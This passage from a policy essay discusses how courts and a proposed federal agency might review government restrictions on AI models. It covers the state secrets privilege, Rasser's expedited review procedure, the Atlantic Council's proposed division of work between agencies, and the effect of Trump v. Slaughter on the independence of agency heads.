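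The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of a lawsuit if disclosing it would harm national security. If the evidence is important enough, the judge may have to dismiss the case. *State Secrets Sidestep*, an article in the *Cato Supreme Court Review*, criticizes the Supreme Court for deferring too much to the government's claim of privilege over information already on the public record. Congress could reduce the problem by passing a law that gives cleared lawyers access to the evidence in any case about an AI restriction, and cancels the restriction if the government refuses to share it.

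### Rasser's proposal for an agency

A court might do better if someone else had already tested the evidence. In July 2026, Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy organization, proposed a new agency to do that. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the June shutdown exposed two separate gaps that Congress would need to fill. The government had no trusted body to evaluate the claim against Anthropic's models, and no law designed for acting on such a claim.

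The agency would normally review a model for 30 days before its release. If a serious threat appeared later, it would follow a faster procedure:

1. The agency would spend up to 72 hours checking the specific claim against the results of its earlier tests.
2. It could then issue a temporary order that matched the danger. A narrow jailbreak might require only a fix and monitoring, while a severe threat could justify restricting access.
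3. An independent evaluator would check the finding.
4. The agency would have to issue a written decision within 30 days, or the order would lapse.
5. The developer could ask a court to review the result, and the government would have the burden of proof.

This procedure would help Marlow. The agency would already have tested the public version with its filter, so it could quickly see that the rival's results differed from its own. It might correct the mistake in three days, before Marlow's lawyers had prepared for a hearing. If the case reached a judge, the record would include independent tests as well as the rival's accusation.

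The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* suggests dividing the work in a similar way between existing agencies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate models, and the Commerce Department's export control bureau could restrict a model only after the center issued a written finding. Congress would receive the finding within 48 hours, and an emergency order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. The paper warns that companies may stop sharing information voluntarily if the government can use it to restrict their products.

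Both plans need a much larger testing center. According to Rasser, the current center has about 30 employees and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped center would cost about $84 million a year.

Independence may be harder to secure than money. Rasser wants the agency's leaders to serve fixed, staggered terms so that politicians have less influence over them. But Caputo explains that in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 decision that had let Congress limit the president's power to fire the heads of expert agencies. So a president could probably fire an official who reached an unwelcome conclusion about a model, even if the official's term had not ended. Federal judges have life tenure, so an expert appointed by one is less exposed to that pressure.

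Rasser's plan would do less about Denby. The review before release would include outside evaluators and unclassified findings, so the agency would find it harder to leave out a damaging experiment. But the burden of proof and the right to go to court mainly protect a developer from a wrongful restriction, and Rasser does not describe a way for anyone to contest a wrongful clearance.

Congress could place an official inside the agency to argue against release. The official could demand the raw test results and require a written answer from the agency's head. Because an agency is not a court, the constitutional requirement of opposing parties would not apply. But the official would need protection from the agency's leaders, and *Slaughter* may make that difficult too.

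A court reviewing the agency's decisions would still have to decide how much to trust them. For agencies' own use of AI, Caputo suggests "deference to audit," under which judges would give weight to an agency's conclusions if it had properly audited its AI tools against set standards. Judges could extend the idea to decisions about companies' models and trust a finding more if independent evaluators had reproduced it.

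That approach depends on agreed standards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that a regulatory plan from OpenAI left the measurement methods, the risk thresholds and the institutions to assess models largely unspecified. Without agreed standards, two competent experts could run the same test on Denby's model and still disagree about whether it passed.
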